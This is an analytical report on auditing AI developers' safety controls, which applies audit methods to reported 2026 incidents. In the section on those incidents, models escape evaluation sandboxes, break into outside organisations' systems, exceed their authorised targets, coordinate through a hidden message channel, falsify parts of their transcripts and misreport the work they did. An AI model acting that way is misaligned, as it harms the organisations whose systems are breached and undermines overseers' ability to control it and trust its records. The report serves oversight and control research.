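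The levels measure how confident the auditor can be in a claim, whatever the claim is. She could be almost certain that staff had followed a useless procedure. Readers would learn little from a label such as "level 3" unless the report also listed the claims she had tested. With that list, they would learn much more than they do from "substantially complied".

Such a list could usefully follow Gomez and colleagues' December 2025 paper on internal audit, which divides the subject of an audit into the model, the system around it and the company's governance. For the coding model, an auditor might check whether the model can carry out a serious attack, whether the filters and access limits would stop a customer who tried, and whether anyone has the power to refuse a release. A strong result in one layer doesn't make up for a gap in another. The Illinois audit mainly covers governance, while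 the NSA review would mainly cover the model.

Embedded evaluators could give outsiders better access to all three layers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting third-party evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a developer for months can see what a four-day test misses, such as a reviewer giving in to pressure or staff restarting a training run after an alarm. She can also come to depend on the people around her. Even with more evidence, she can provide an audit conclusion only if she has agreed criteria and is free to report a bad result to someone outside the company.

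| Law or proposal | Did staff follow the procedure? | Was the procedure adequate? | Did it achieve its objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, against the developer's own framework | Mainly whether controls ensure compliance | Only indirectly, through the ban on false statements |
| White House Accord | Yes | Only on the broader reading of "as intended" | No express conclusion |
| American AI Security Act | Not the main question | Partly, through information on safety tests | Partly, by examining dangerous capabilities |
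| California SB 813 (2025 form) | Yes, against the certifier's requirements | Yes, through the attorney general's approval of the plan | Depends on the plan |
| Regulatory markets | Left to the private regulator | Left to the private regulator | Yes, against the government's targets |
| AI Assurance Levels | Yes | Yes, where standards exist | Yes, where the developer makes a claim about it |

### Are auditors' safety judgments too subjective?

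TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objects that without national standards, auditors would make subjective judgments about safety. Competent auditors may disagree about the same developer if they have no agreed benchmark.

TechNet's objection is much stronger against some of these schemes than others. An Illinois auditor who compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework doesn't have to decide how much hacking ability is too much. She has to judge what is "substantial", but auditors routinely make similar judgments. If she also judged the threshold itself, TechNet's complaint would be fair. Illinois has reduced the subjectivity largely by not asking the auditor whether the threshold is right, which is the most important question.

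Supporters of independent audits can reply that somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and at present the developer does. According to the National Law Review, the underlying principle is that management should not be the only party to decide whether its controls work. It also argues that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing could remain useful for longer than detailed technical rules, which is a reason not to wait for a complete national standard. Financial auditors already judge uncertain estimates, such as a bank's loan losses, but they have professional standards for doing so. AI auditors will need similar standards before readers can compare their reports.

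I find the reply a convincing argument for having auditors, but a less convincing one for letting them declare a model "safe".

### Would competing auditors give false comfort?

Keller Scholl makes nearly the opposite complaint, that auditors who compete for developers' business would give a false sense of safety. Suppose three of ten developers have serious weaknesses, and a strict auditor would find all three while a lenient one would find none. If those three developers hire the lenient auditor, all ten get clean reports. If the public became less cautious as a result, it would be worse off than with no audits.

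The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result only partly deals with this, because the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The law also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services. In the research on American control reports, companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were less likely to disclose weaknesses.

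Supporters of licensed verifiers answer that the government would supervise the competition. A verifier that attracted clients by being lenient would risk its licence, and with it all of its business. This would work if the government could tell which verifiers were lenient. It could judge verifiers of car safety by crashes, but a lenient verifier of frontier models might go for decades without a catastrophe among its clients. A licensing agency would have to check the verifiers' work directly, for example by repeating some of their tests or giving them models with known flaws.

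The Accord has no such supervisor. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, whose certification arm issued Anthropic's ISO certificate. The firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain business if companies had to use accredited auditors. Her question is still fair, because six of the world's most powerful technology companies are supposed to have hired an auditor by the end of December, and the Accord lets each of them decide who is qualified.

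## What would control tests have shown in the AI incidents of 2026?

No audit under the Illinois law or the White House Accord had begun when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during evaluations in the spring and summer of 2026. The public reports give enough detail to ask what an auditor would have found if she had tested the controls shortly before. Each likely finding is one of five kinds:

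- No control existed.
- A control existed on paper, but nobody operated it.
- Staff operated the control, but its design was too weak to meet the objective.
- The control worked and stopped a harm.
- The public reports leave the answer unclear.

Nobody ran these tests, so every statement about what they would have found is an inference, including those the companies make about themselves.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

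OpenAI measures how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. For these evaluations, it switches off some safeguards and relies on isolation instead. In July, each agent (a copy of a model with tools) ran in an environment without direct internet access and got its software from an internal package service. Agents found a way out through that service, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

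A test of release reviews would not have helped, because most of the activity came from a research prototype that, according to OpenAI, was never intended for release. The hypothetical developer's 25 signed forms would all have been for other models.

The relevant control was the isolation, which would have left network settings, a list of permitted destinations and connection logs. An auditor who read only the design documents would probably have been satisfied, because they described a closed environment. An auditor who checked the configuration might have noticed that many agents shared a service with a route to the outside. The logs would probably have shown more, since OpenAI dates the first outside access through the service to 26 May, six weeks before the July escape, and an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access at about that time. An auditor would probably have concluded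 that staff operated the isolation but its design was too weak.

A live test is harder to judge. After agents took over the package service in late June, OpenAI rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it had found. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Evaluations resumed the next day, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the internet. An auditor who had made only those three attempts would have passed the repair. By the sampling formula, three failed attempts in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 63 per cent, even if the attempts are independent.

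The July escape used a vulnerability nobody had known about. An auditor would probably have needed testers as capable as the models, or the models themselves, and plenty of time to find it. OpenAI does not say whether anyone tested the rebuilt service that thoroughly, or who approved the restart, so it is unclear what an auditor would have concluded about that control.

### Alerts that staff investigated

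On 27 June, a security tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signals that the company missed or did not act on.

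The response to this alert probably left a complete record of the alert, an investigation and a decision. An auditor who checked that staff investigate every alert would probably have recorded a pass. OpenAI has not published the rule in force at the time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff broke it. But its corrective steps include defining which behaviour requires escalation and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old procedure had a design fault because it left too much to the judgement of whoever was on call.

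Reperformance might not have exposed it. A second expert with the same file could easily have agreed with the first, because people expect to see signs of hacking during a hacking test. Interviews might have worked better. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. An auditor who had read the June file and then spoken to those leaders would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

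Monitoring of the models' written reasoning had a simpler gap, because OpenAI had concentrated it on internal coding work rather than research workloads such as these evaluations. An auditor could probably have found this from documents alone, by comparing a list of everything that runs capable models with a list of what the monitors cover. The comparison would have shown little or no monitoring for most research workloads.

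OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an alert helps only if somebody then stops the run, and nobody did so in June.

OpenAI has since set a stricter rule, under which responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the rule was in force and the alert was severe enough to trigger it, staff were probably about two hours late, which would be a deviation. They may also have had a good reason to think at first that the alert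 was false. In an ordinary control test, an auditor with the alert and shutdown logs could quickly settle whether staff followed the rule.

The auditor would have to choose her logs carefully. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may be about different records, and the published accounts do not fully reconcile them. The safe course is to compare transcripts with records that the agents cannot alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

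### An open connection at Anthropic's testing partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the access.

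All six runs involved an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that helps Anthropic test models. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

The environment should have been sealed before the evaluation began. Inspecting Anthropic's documents would probably have given false comfort, since the instructions to the model stated that there was no connection. Comparing both companies' specifications might have revealed the misunderstanding if they had written down their assumptions. A configuration check would very probably have exposed the problem, and so would the simplest live test, trying to open a public web page from inside the environment. The tester wouldn't have needed to be a skilled attacker, as she would have at OpenAI, but she would have needed permission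 to test Irregular's machines. An audit limited to Anthropic's own systems would have missed the fault.

This case involves two controls, sealing the environment and checking that it had been sealed. Both companies relied on the seal, but nobody put it in place. The check apparently did not exist, at least not as a requirement before every evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before each evaluation, which should leave a dated record that an auditor can sample.

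Anthropic did have a control for checking results. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Random sampling is a poor way to find six runs in 141,006. A sample of 25 would have had about a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and Anthropic would have had to review about 55,000 transcripts to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Once it searched specifically for internet access, it found all three incidents within two days.

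The August account also reports that automated monitors flagged flaws in some of Anthropic's training environments, but human reviewers wrongly marked the warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer. As with OpenAI's June alert, an auditor who counted resolved warnings would probably have found nothing wrong, but one who reperformed a sample of the dismissals would have had a good chance of finding the mistakes. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

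Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic itself. At the end of August it was still planning an independent review with METR.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September, a review seems to have worked. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the coverage does not name.

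The procedure was a set of safety tests before release, followed by a decision. It should have left test results, a written standard and a record of who decided and when. An auditor could have compared the results with the standard and repeated the tests to see whether the results were the same.

A test would probably have found that the control worked. It is less certain that the control prevented harm, because nobody can observe what the model would have done if customers had used it. OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a flagship model, which is good evidence that its review is more than a formality. But it is unclear from the public reports whether the model failed a fixed threshold or managers made a judgment. Jain spoke of a trade-off, which sounds more like a judgment. The decision also came days after OpenAI had paused other work on its most capable models, and the same results might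 have led to a release at a calmer time.

One refusal is weak evidence of how sensitive a review is, and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, had passed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, in its simulations, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results can be right, but someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have had too much confidence in GPT-6 Astra.

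OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving 6.1, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An auditor should ask for its results on the two evaluations that counted against 6.1, and check that OpenAI did not lower the standard during those seven weeks.

### Which tests would have exposed the weaknesses?

| Control | Likely finding | Would documents have exposed a weakness? | What else might have? |
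|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolation of evaluations | Weak design | Probably not | Connection logs; a very demanding live test |
| OpenAI's handling of the 27 June alert | Weak design | Probably not | Interviews with the leaders in charge |
| OpenAI's monitoring of research workloads | Little or no control | Probably | A harmless planted warning sign |
| Testing of the rebuilt package service | Unclear | Yes, if no test record existed | Repeating the test |
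| OpenAI's 30-minute rule on 20 September | Possibly not operated | Probably, from the logs | A surprise drill |
| Sealing of Irregular's environment | Not operated | Probably not | A configuration check or simple live test |
| Verification before Anthropic's evaluations | No control | Probably | Asking both companies who checks |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently worked | No weakness known | Repeating the evaluations |

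Every entry about a possible test is an inference. If the entries are roughly right, reading documents is a decent way to find missing controls but a poor way to find weak ones. A full control test, which includes design effectiveness, could have found most of the other faults. A competent auditor using ordinary methods would probably have missed only the flaw in the rebuilt package service. To find it, she would have needed to attack the system as hard as the agents did.

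### How far do three cases generalise?

Three cases can show that something is possible, such as a breach two weeks after a properly investigated alert, but not how often it happens. Two of these cases became public because something had gone wrong, and the third because developers rarely shelve a major model on safety grounds. Even if ordinary control tests caught nine faults in ten, every incident in the news could come from the faults they missed, and readers would conclude that such tests never work.

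Many faults also cause no incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's own report, mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. When Anthropic later checked its internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. An estimate of how often controls fail would have to include faults like these, as well as the controls that worked.

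There is also little evidence on causes. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but the company's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent inquiries into whether a developer's fixes address the root causes, and accepts that such inquiries could take weeks or months.

The imagined auditor probably looks too good because she knows in hindsight which controls to test. A real auditor in the spring of 2026 would have had to choose from a long list. Anthropic's experience suggests how hard that choice was. From April, the company prioritised hardening its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it says this work missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

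## How can an auditor test a safety review's conclusions and report what was found?

An auditor can measure how well a safety review catches problems, even though she cannot know which control will fail next. At the hypothetical developer, she has already found 25 clean reviews. Suppose the board asks her whether those reviews would have stopped a dangerous model.

### Six steps from a claim to a report

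"Our models are safe" is too vague to test. "In 2026, our reviewers would have refused at least 70 per cent of candidates whose files showed a breach of our limits" is much better, because it names a period, a population, a kind of failure and a number. An engagement that goes beyond signatures could then run as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer write down the exact claim.
2. They agree criteria for an adequate review before anyone sees a result.
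3. She tests whether reviews took place as the policy requires.
4. She tests whether reviewers catch problems that she knows are there.
5. She compares earlier approvals with what people have since learned about the models.
6. She words the report so that it claims no more than her evidence supports.

ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for such work and covers assurance on subjects other than historical accounts. The IAASB writes it, and national bodies publish their own editions, such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). An auditor should accept an engagement only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers.

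The developer's policy may be a suitable standard for judging whether staff followed it, but not for judging whether the review was adequate. For the second purpose, a policy is incomplete if it ignores what a model can do with internet access, and it is not neutral if managers raised its danger threshold to let the next model through. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who discovers such a fault after starting work should consider withdrawing. If she stays, she can't give a clean conclusion.

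Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the criteria and metrics themselves, instead of validating the developer's choices. This makes it harder for a developer to choose an easy test, but two auditors might then hold similar developers to different standards. Listing the criteria in the report would at least let readers see the difference. The test cases should stay secret, or the developer could prepare for them.

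### A second judgment on selected releases

An auditor can test the reviewers' conclusions by having an outside expert judge some of the same releases. The expert gets the raw test results and access to the model, but does not learn what the reviewers decided. This method resembles the independent expectation that a financial auditor may develop for an accounting estimate. It goes further than reperformance because the expert can run new tests.

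Testing a safety review's conclusions takes a lot of time. If each release needs 20 working days, the minimum that the evaluators' voluntary standard often recommends, 25 releases would take one team about two years.

Choosing the releases at random would also waste much of that effort. Under the earlier assumptions, the review approves 965 of 1,000 candidates, including 15 unsafe ones. Even a perfect expert who examined 25 random releases would find no unsafe ones about two-thirds of the time. The auditor would do better to pick the most capable models, those that scored just under a limit, and those the developer approved in a hurry. She could then learn a good deal about those releases, but she couldn't use the sampling formula to extend the result to the rest of the year.

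Disagreement between the expert and the reviewer is also hard to interpret. Suppose the expert would have refused two of five releases. If the reviewer overlooked a bad result, that is an error. If both saw the same result but differed over how much risk is acceptable, the criteria are too vague, which is also worth reporting. Agreement may be falsely reassuring if the two trained in the same methods.

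### Looking back at earlier approvals

The auditor can also check last year's approvals against what people have since learned about those models, including from incident reports, outside research, and ways users found around the safeguards. If the developer kept the old models, the auditor can run this year's better tests on them. Financial auditors similarly use later events to check estimates.

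For each problem that came to light, the auditor asks what the reviewer could have known. If the problem was in the file, the reviewer missed it. If it wasn't, but the methods of the time would have revealed it, the evaluators' tests were too weak. If nobody could reasonably have found the problem before release, it is poor evidence against the review, though it shows the limits of testing before release. A retrospective audit of OpenAI's approval of GPT-6 Astra would have to account for the UK AI Security Institute's less reassuring simulations. The auditor would ask whether OpenAI's reviewers knew of those results and, if not, whether OpenAI's own tests could have produced them.

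An auditor can roughly estimate a review's sensitivity, the share of unsafe models it catches, by looking back at past decisions. Suppose reviewers correctly refused seven unsafe models last year, and later evidence shows that three models they approved were also unsafe. They caught seven of the ten known cases, or 70 per cent. This figure is probably too high, because it leaves out unsafe models that nobody has noticed yet. If there are three of those, the true share is seven out of 13, or 54 per cent.

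Reading incident records takes little work. Running new tests on old models takes more, and it is impossible if the developer has deleted the models or can't recreate the tools the models used. The main weakness is that the evidence comes late, possibly after the harm. Hindsight is another problem, since an expert who knows that a model misbehaved will find warning signs in almost any file. The auditor can reduce this bias by mixing in files for models that caused no known trouble and not telling the expert which are which.

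### Review files with planted flaws

The auditor can measure sensitivity without waiting for a real failure by planting flaws in some ordinary review files. One file might contain a score over the limit, another might lack a required test, a third might have results for the wrong version of the model, and a fourth might include a transcript in which the model does something alarming that the summary leaves out. She then puts these files into the reviewers' normal queue along with sound ones.

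An auditor who plants flaws in some files should also include files without flaws, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted flaw. At least one senior person at the developer must know about the test so that nobody releases a model based on a doctored file.

Suppose the auditor plants 20 flawed files and the reviewers refuse 18. The observed sensitivity is 90 per cent, but 20 files is a small sample. To find a lower bound, she asks how low the true sensitivity s could be before a result this good became implausible, again meaning a chance of 5 per cent. The chance of catching at least 18 of 20 is

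190 × s^18 × (1 − s)^2 + 20 × s^19 × (1 − s) + s^20

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives s ≈ 0.717. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on sensitivity is therefore about 72 per cent.

She can now complete the earlier calculation, using the 11.3 per cent bound on skipped reviews and the assumption that 5 per cent of candidates are unsafe. The share of candidates that are both unsafe and released is at most

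0.05 × (1 − 0.717 × 0.887) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 per cent. If reviewers really catch 90 per cent and staff never skip a review, the share is only 0.5 per cent.

Confidence in the combined figure is below 95 per cent but at least 90 per cent. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, the auditor could calculate each bound at 97.5 per cent confidence, which would raise the combined figure from 1.8 to about 2.1 per cent.

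Neither level of confidence covers the assumptions. Nobody has measured the 5 per cent, and the table shows how much other changes would matter.

| What changes in the example | Upper limit on unsafe releases per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| The auditor checks every release and finds no skipped reviews | 14 |
| Reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted flaws, not 18 of 20 | 13 |
| Evaluators' tests reveal only 60% of unsafe candidates to the reviewer | 31 |
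| Planted flaws represent half of the real ones, and reviewers miss all the others | 34 |
| 10% of candidates are unsafe | 36 |
| Staff skip the review of every unsafe candidate | 50 |

The fourth row describes a serious limit of the method. A flaw planted in a file tests whether the reviewer reads the file well, but the file may not mention the model's most dangerous ability. To test the evaluators too, the auditor would need models with planted flaws (the "model organisms" from the discussion of safety cases), which are much harder to make than flawed files.

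The fifth row is about whether planted flaws resemble real ones. Auditors can plant only the flaws they can think of, and the developer has probably thought of many of the same ones. Some flaws that reviewers easily miss are also hard to invent, such as a set of results that are each acceptable but together suggest that a model is hiding its abilities. Auditors can more easily plant a score over the limit, but reviewers are also more likely to catch it. Planted flaws may also be clumsier than real ones, for example if the altered score doesn't match a chart elsewhere in the file. Reviewers who realise they are being tested will read more carefully than usual. Spreading the 20 files over several months would help, because real flaws are rare and a reviewer who found three in a week would become suspicious.

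The auditor should examine the two misses as carefully as she would examine deviations. Suppose she planted five files of each of the four kinds, and both misses were files with missing tests. Reviewers then caught three of the five files of that kind, which gives a lower bound of only 19 per cent on the catch rate. The overall rate of 90 per cent would hide a gap that the developer could probably close with a simple checklist.

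Building 20 convincing files might take specialists several weeks, and reviewers will lose time on candidates that don't exist. Some reviewers may also resent the deception.

### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance or findings alone

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, she states her conclusion in a positive form, such as "in our opinion, the developer complied". For limited assurance, she may do considerably less work, for example by relying more on staff interviews, examining fewer files and testing few or no controls. She then states her conclusion in a negative form, reporting only whether she noticed anything that makes her believe the claim is materially wrong. The report must also tell readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

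Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. Under the standard, the level is a matter of professional judgment that auditors can't ordinarily quantify, so "reasonable assurance" does not mean "95 per cent confidence".

The auditor can also report findings without giving a conclusion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), she and the client agree on exactly what she will do. She then does it and reports the results as facts that another practitioner could reproduce, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions.

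| Engagement | How she might report on the 25 reviews |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer followed its review policy in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer broke its review policy." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared the date of each of 25 reviews with the release date. All 25 reviews came first." |

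Agreed-upon procedures suit a field without settled benchmarks because the auditor can report a finding such as "Reviewers refused 18 of 20 altered files" without deciding whether 18 is enough. The drawback is that the developer helps to choose the procedures. ISRS 4400 forbids the auditor to accept procedures that she knows are inappropriate for the purpose, and one warning sign it gives is a choice of procedures intended to bias readers' decisions. But she must state in her report that she makes no representation about whether the procedures are appropriate, and warn that further procedures might have brought other matters to light. The international ethics code for accountants doesn't require her to be independent for this kind of work, although a law or contract may, and she must state in the report whether she was required to be.

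ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, each with its own level of assurance. For example, she could give reasonable assurance that reviews took place and limited assurance on how well reviewers catch problems. This is more informative than a single overall conclusion, as long as readers notice which level applies to which conclusion.

### Do readers understand the difference?

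Readers often misunderstand audit reports. The *expectation gap* is the difference between what readers think a report means and what it actually means. The term also covers what people think auditors should do. Auditors don't offer absolute assurance about errors or fraud, but in a 1994 American survey of investors, 47 per cent wanted it for material errors in accounts and 71 per cent wanted it for fraud.

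Better wording can close only part of the expectation gap. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews decades of surveys. In a New Zealand study from 1993, half of the gap came from standards that required too little of auditors, 34 per cent from unreasonable expectations and 16 per cent from work that the public thought substandard. The professional body ACCA similarly divides the gap into a knowledge gap, a performance gap and an "evolution gap". It is reasonable to expect an AI safety auditor to have considered whether the models are safe. A clearer disclaimer would help to keep readers from assuming that the auditor had done so, but they would still not know whether the models are safe.

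The evidence on wording is mixed. Several studies in Quick's review found that longer explanations brought readers' views closer to auditors' on the points explained. One found that new wording removed some misunderstandings and created others. In another, the longer report raised readers' expectations about matters it didn't mention (a halo effect). In an experiment with German auditors and users of accounts, *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012) compared a report containing the standard explanations with one that gave only the opinion, and found that the explanations did not narrow the gap.

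Direct comparisons seem to work better. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, tested sentences that compare the evidence and assurance in limited and reasonable assurance engagements. Without these sentences, readers could not tell the two levels apart. When only the limited assurance report included them, as the rules then required, only better-informed readers could tell the difference. When both reports included them, less-informed readers could too.

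But readers may notice that limited assurance is weaker than reasonable assurance and still misjudge how much weaker it is. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave 117 MBA students and 110 experienced auditors a fictional company's disclosure about its water use, with either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. The limited report stated that the work was substantially less in scope and did not provide reasonable assurance. The students trusted the limited report less than the reasonable one, but still more than the auditors did. The two groups' trust in the reasonable report did not differ significantly. Inattention is an unlikely explanation for these results, because participants had to answer questions about the report correctly before they could continue.

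The statistical evidence for this pattern is modest, and water use at an electronics company is very different from AI safety. The study is still a reason for caution, because companies tend to buy limited assurance when they have a choice. Bhaskar and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than one in ten large American companies with sustainability reports pay for reasonable assurance. The White House Accord doesn't specify a level of assurance. For AI safety reviews, a narrow claim with reasonable assurance is probably safer than a broad claim with limited assurance, since readers are likely to overestimate the second.

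Where a law prescribes the auditor's wording, ISAE 3000 requires her to consider whether readers might misunderstand it and whether an extra explanation would help. An Illinois auditor who has to report whether a developer "substantially complied" could add that she compared its conduct with its own framework and did not judge the framework's thresholds. Under the standard, auditors also should not use a symbol to express a conclusion unless the written report is readily available alongside it, so a "safety audited" badge on a chatbot would need a link to the report.

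### Two model paragraphs

For the hypothetical developer, a conclusion on process alone might read:

> In our opinion, the developer carried out its safety reviews in 2026 as its written policy requires, in all material respects. We drew 25 of the year's releases at random from production logs. For each one, an authorised reviewer had signed a complete review before release. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 11.3 per cent of the year's releases could have lacked such a review. We did not assess whether the policy's limits are adequate or whether reviewers would recognise an unsafe model. We express no conclusion on the safety of any model.

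The auditor can write the first sentence only if the agreed criteria allow a rate of 11.3 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, she needs the larger sample of 59 clean reviews.

If she has also planted flaws, she could add:

> To test whether reviewers notice problems, we placed 20 flawed files among their ordinary work over six months. The flaws were of the four kinds listed in the annex, and the reviewers refused 18 of the files. In our opinion, reviewers would have refused at least 70 per cent of files with this mix of flaws. We do not know how closely these flaws resemble those of an unsafe model, and we did not test for dangers that the developer's own evaluations failed to reveal. We express no conclusion on how many unsafe models the developer released, or on whether any model is safe. Readers should not rely on this result after a major change to the review, the evaluations or the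 kind of model under review.

The second paragraph leaves out the 1.8 per cent figure because it depends on an assumption about how many candidates are unsafe. The auditor could put the figure in an annex alongside the assumption.

The last sentence follows a proposal from Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should state the conditions under which they remain valid and lapse automatically when those conditions change. This matters most for conclusions about models. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and assurance about governance to last longest. They cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so three releases could each make an annual report out of date before the next report is published.

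### Does the auditor take over management's decision?

An auditor can judge a safety review without making the managers' decision for them, though managers may object that she is doing exactly that. Under ISAE 3000, the company remains responsible for the subject of the engagement, and the auditor gives an independent conclusion about it. In the example, she reports how well the developer's reviewers decide whether to release a model, but she doesn't make that decision herself. The board can disagree with her and carry on.

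The objection is much stronger if the developer asks her to approve each launch. She would then be part of the control and would be auditing her own decisions the following year, so she should refuse that role. Refusing may be difficult for an evaluator embedded in the company, because colleagues will ask her whether a model looks ready.

A second objection is that auditors don't know enough about AI to judge whether a model is dangerous. Most accountants don't, but they can use specialists, as financial auditors do to value complicated assets. The auditor has to check that a specialist is competent and objective, and whether the specialist has any ties to the developer. She must also understand the field well enough to agree the scope of the work and decide whether the result is adequate for her purposes. Using a specialist doesn't reduce her responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB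 (2026) has amended its standards to reflect new ethics rules on external experts. The amendments apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

Using specialists doesn't fully answer the objection. If a biologist says that a test could not have missed a dangerous ability and the auditor doesn't know how to question that, the auditor is just passing on the biologist's opinion. ISAE 3000 requires the person in charge to know the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. That person need not be an accountant, provided they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. An evaluation organisation could therefore lead the engagement and hire people who know how to sample records and write assurance reports. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest subcontracting or forming consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise.

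Finding independent specialists may be harder than finding competent ones, since many have worked for the leading developers or hope to. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, but these would further reduce the already small number of specialists available. An auditor who can't find anyone suitable should narrow the engagement. She could still report that reviewers refused 18 of 20 flawed files and let the board decide whether that is good enough.
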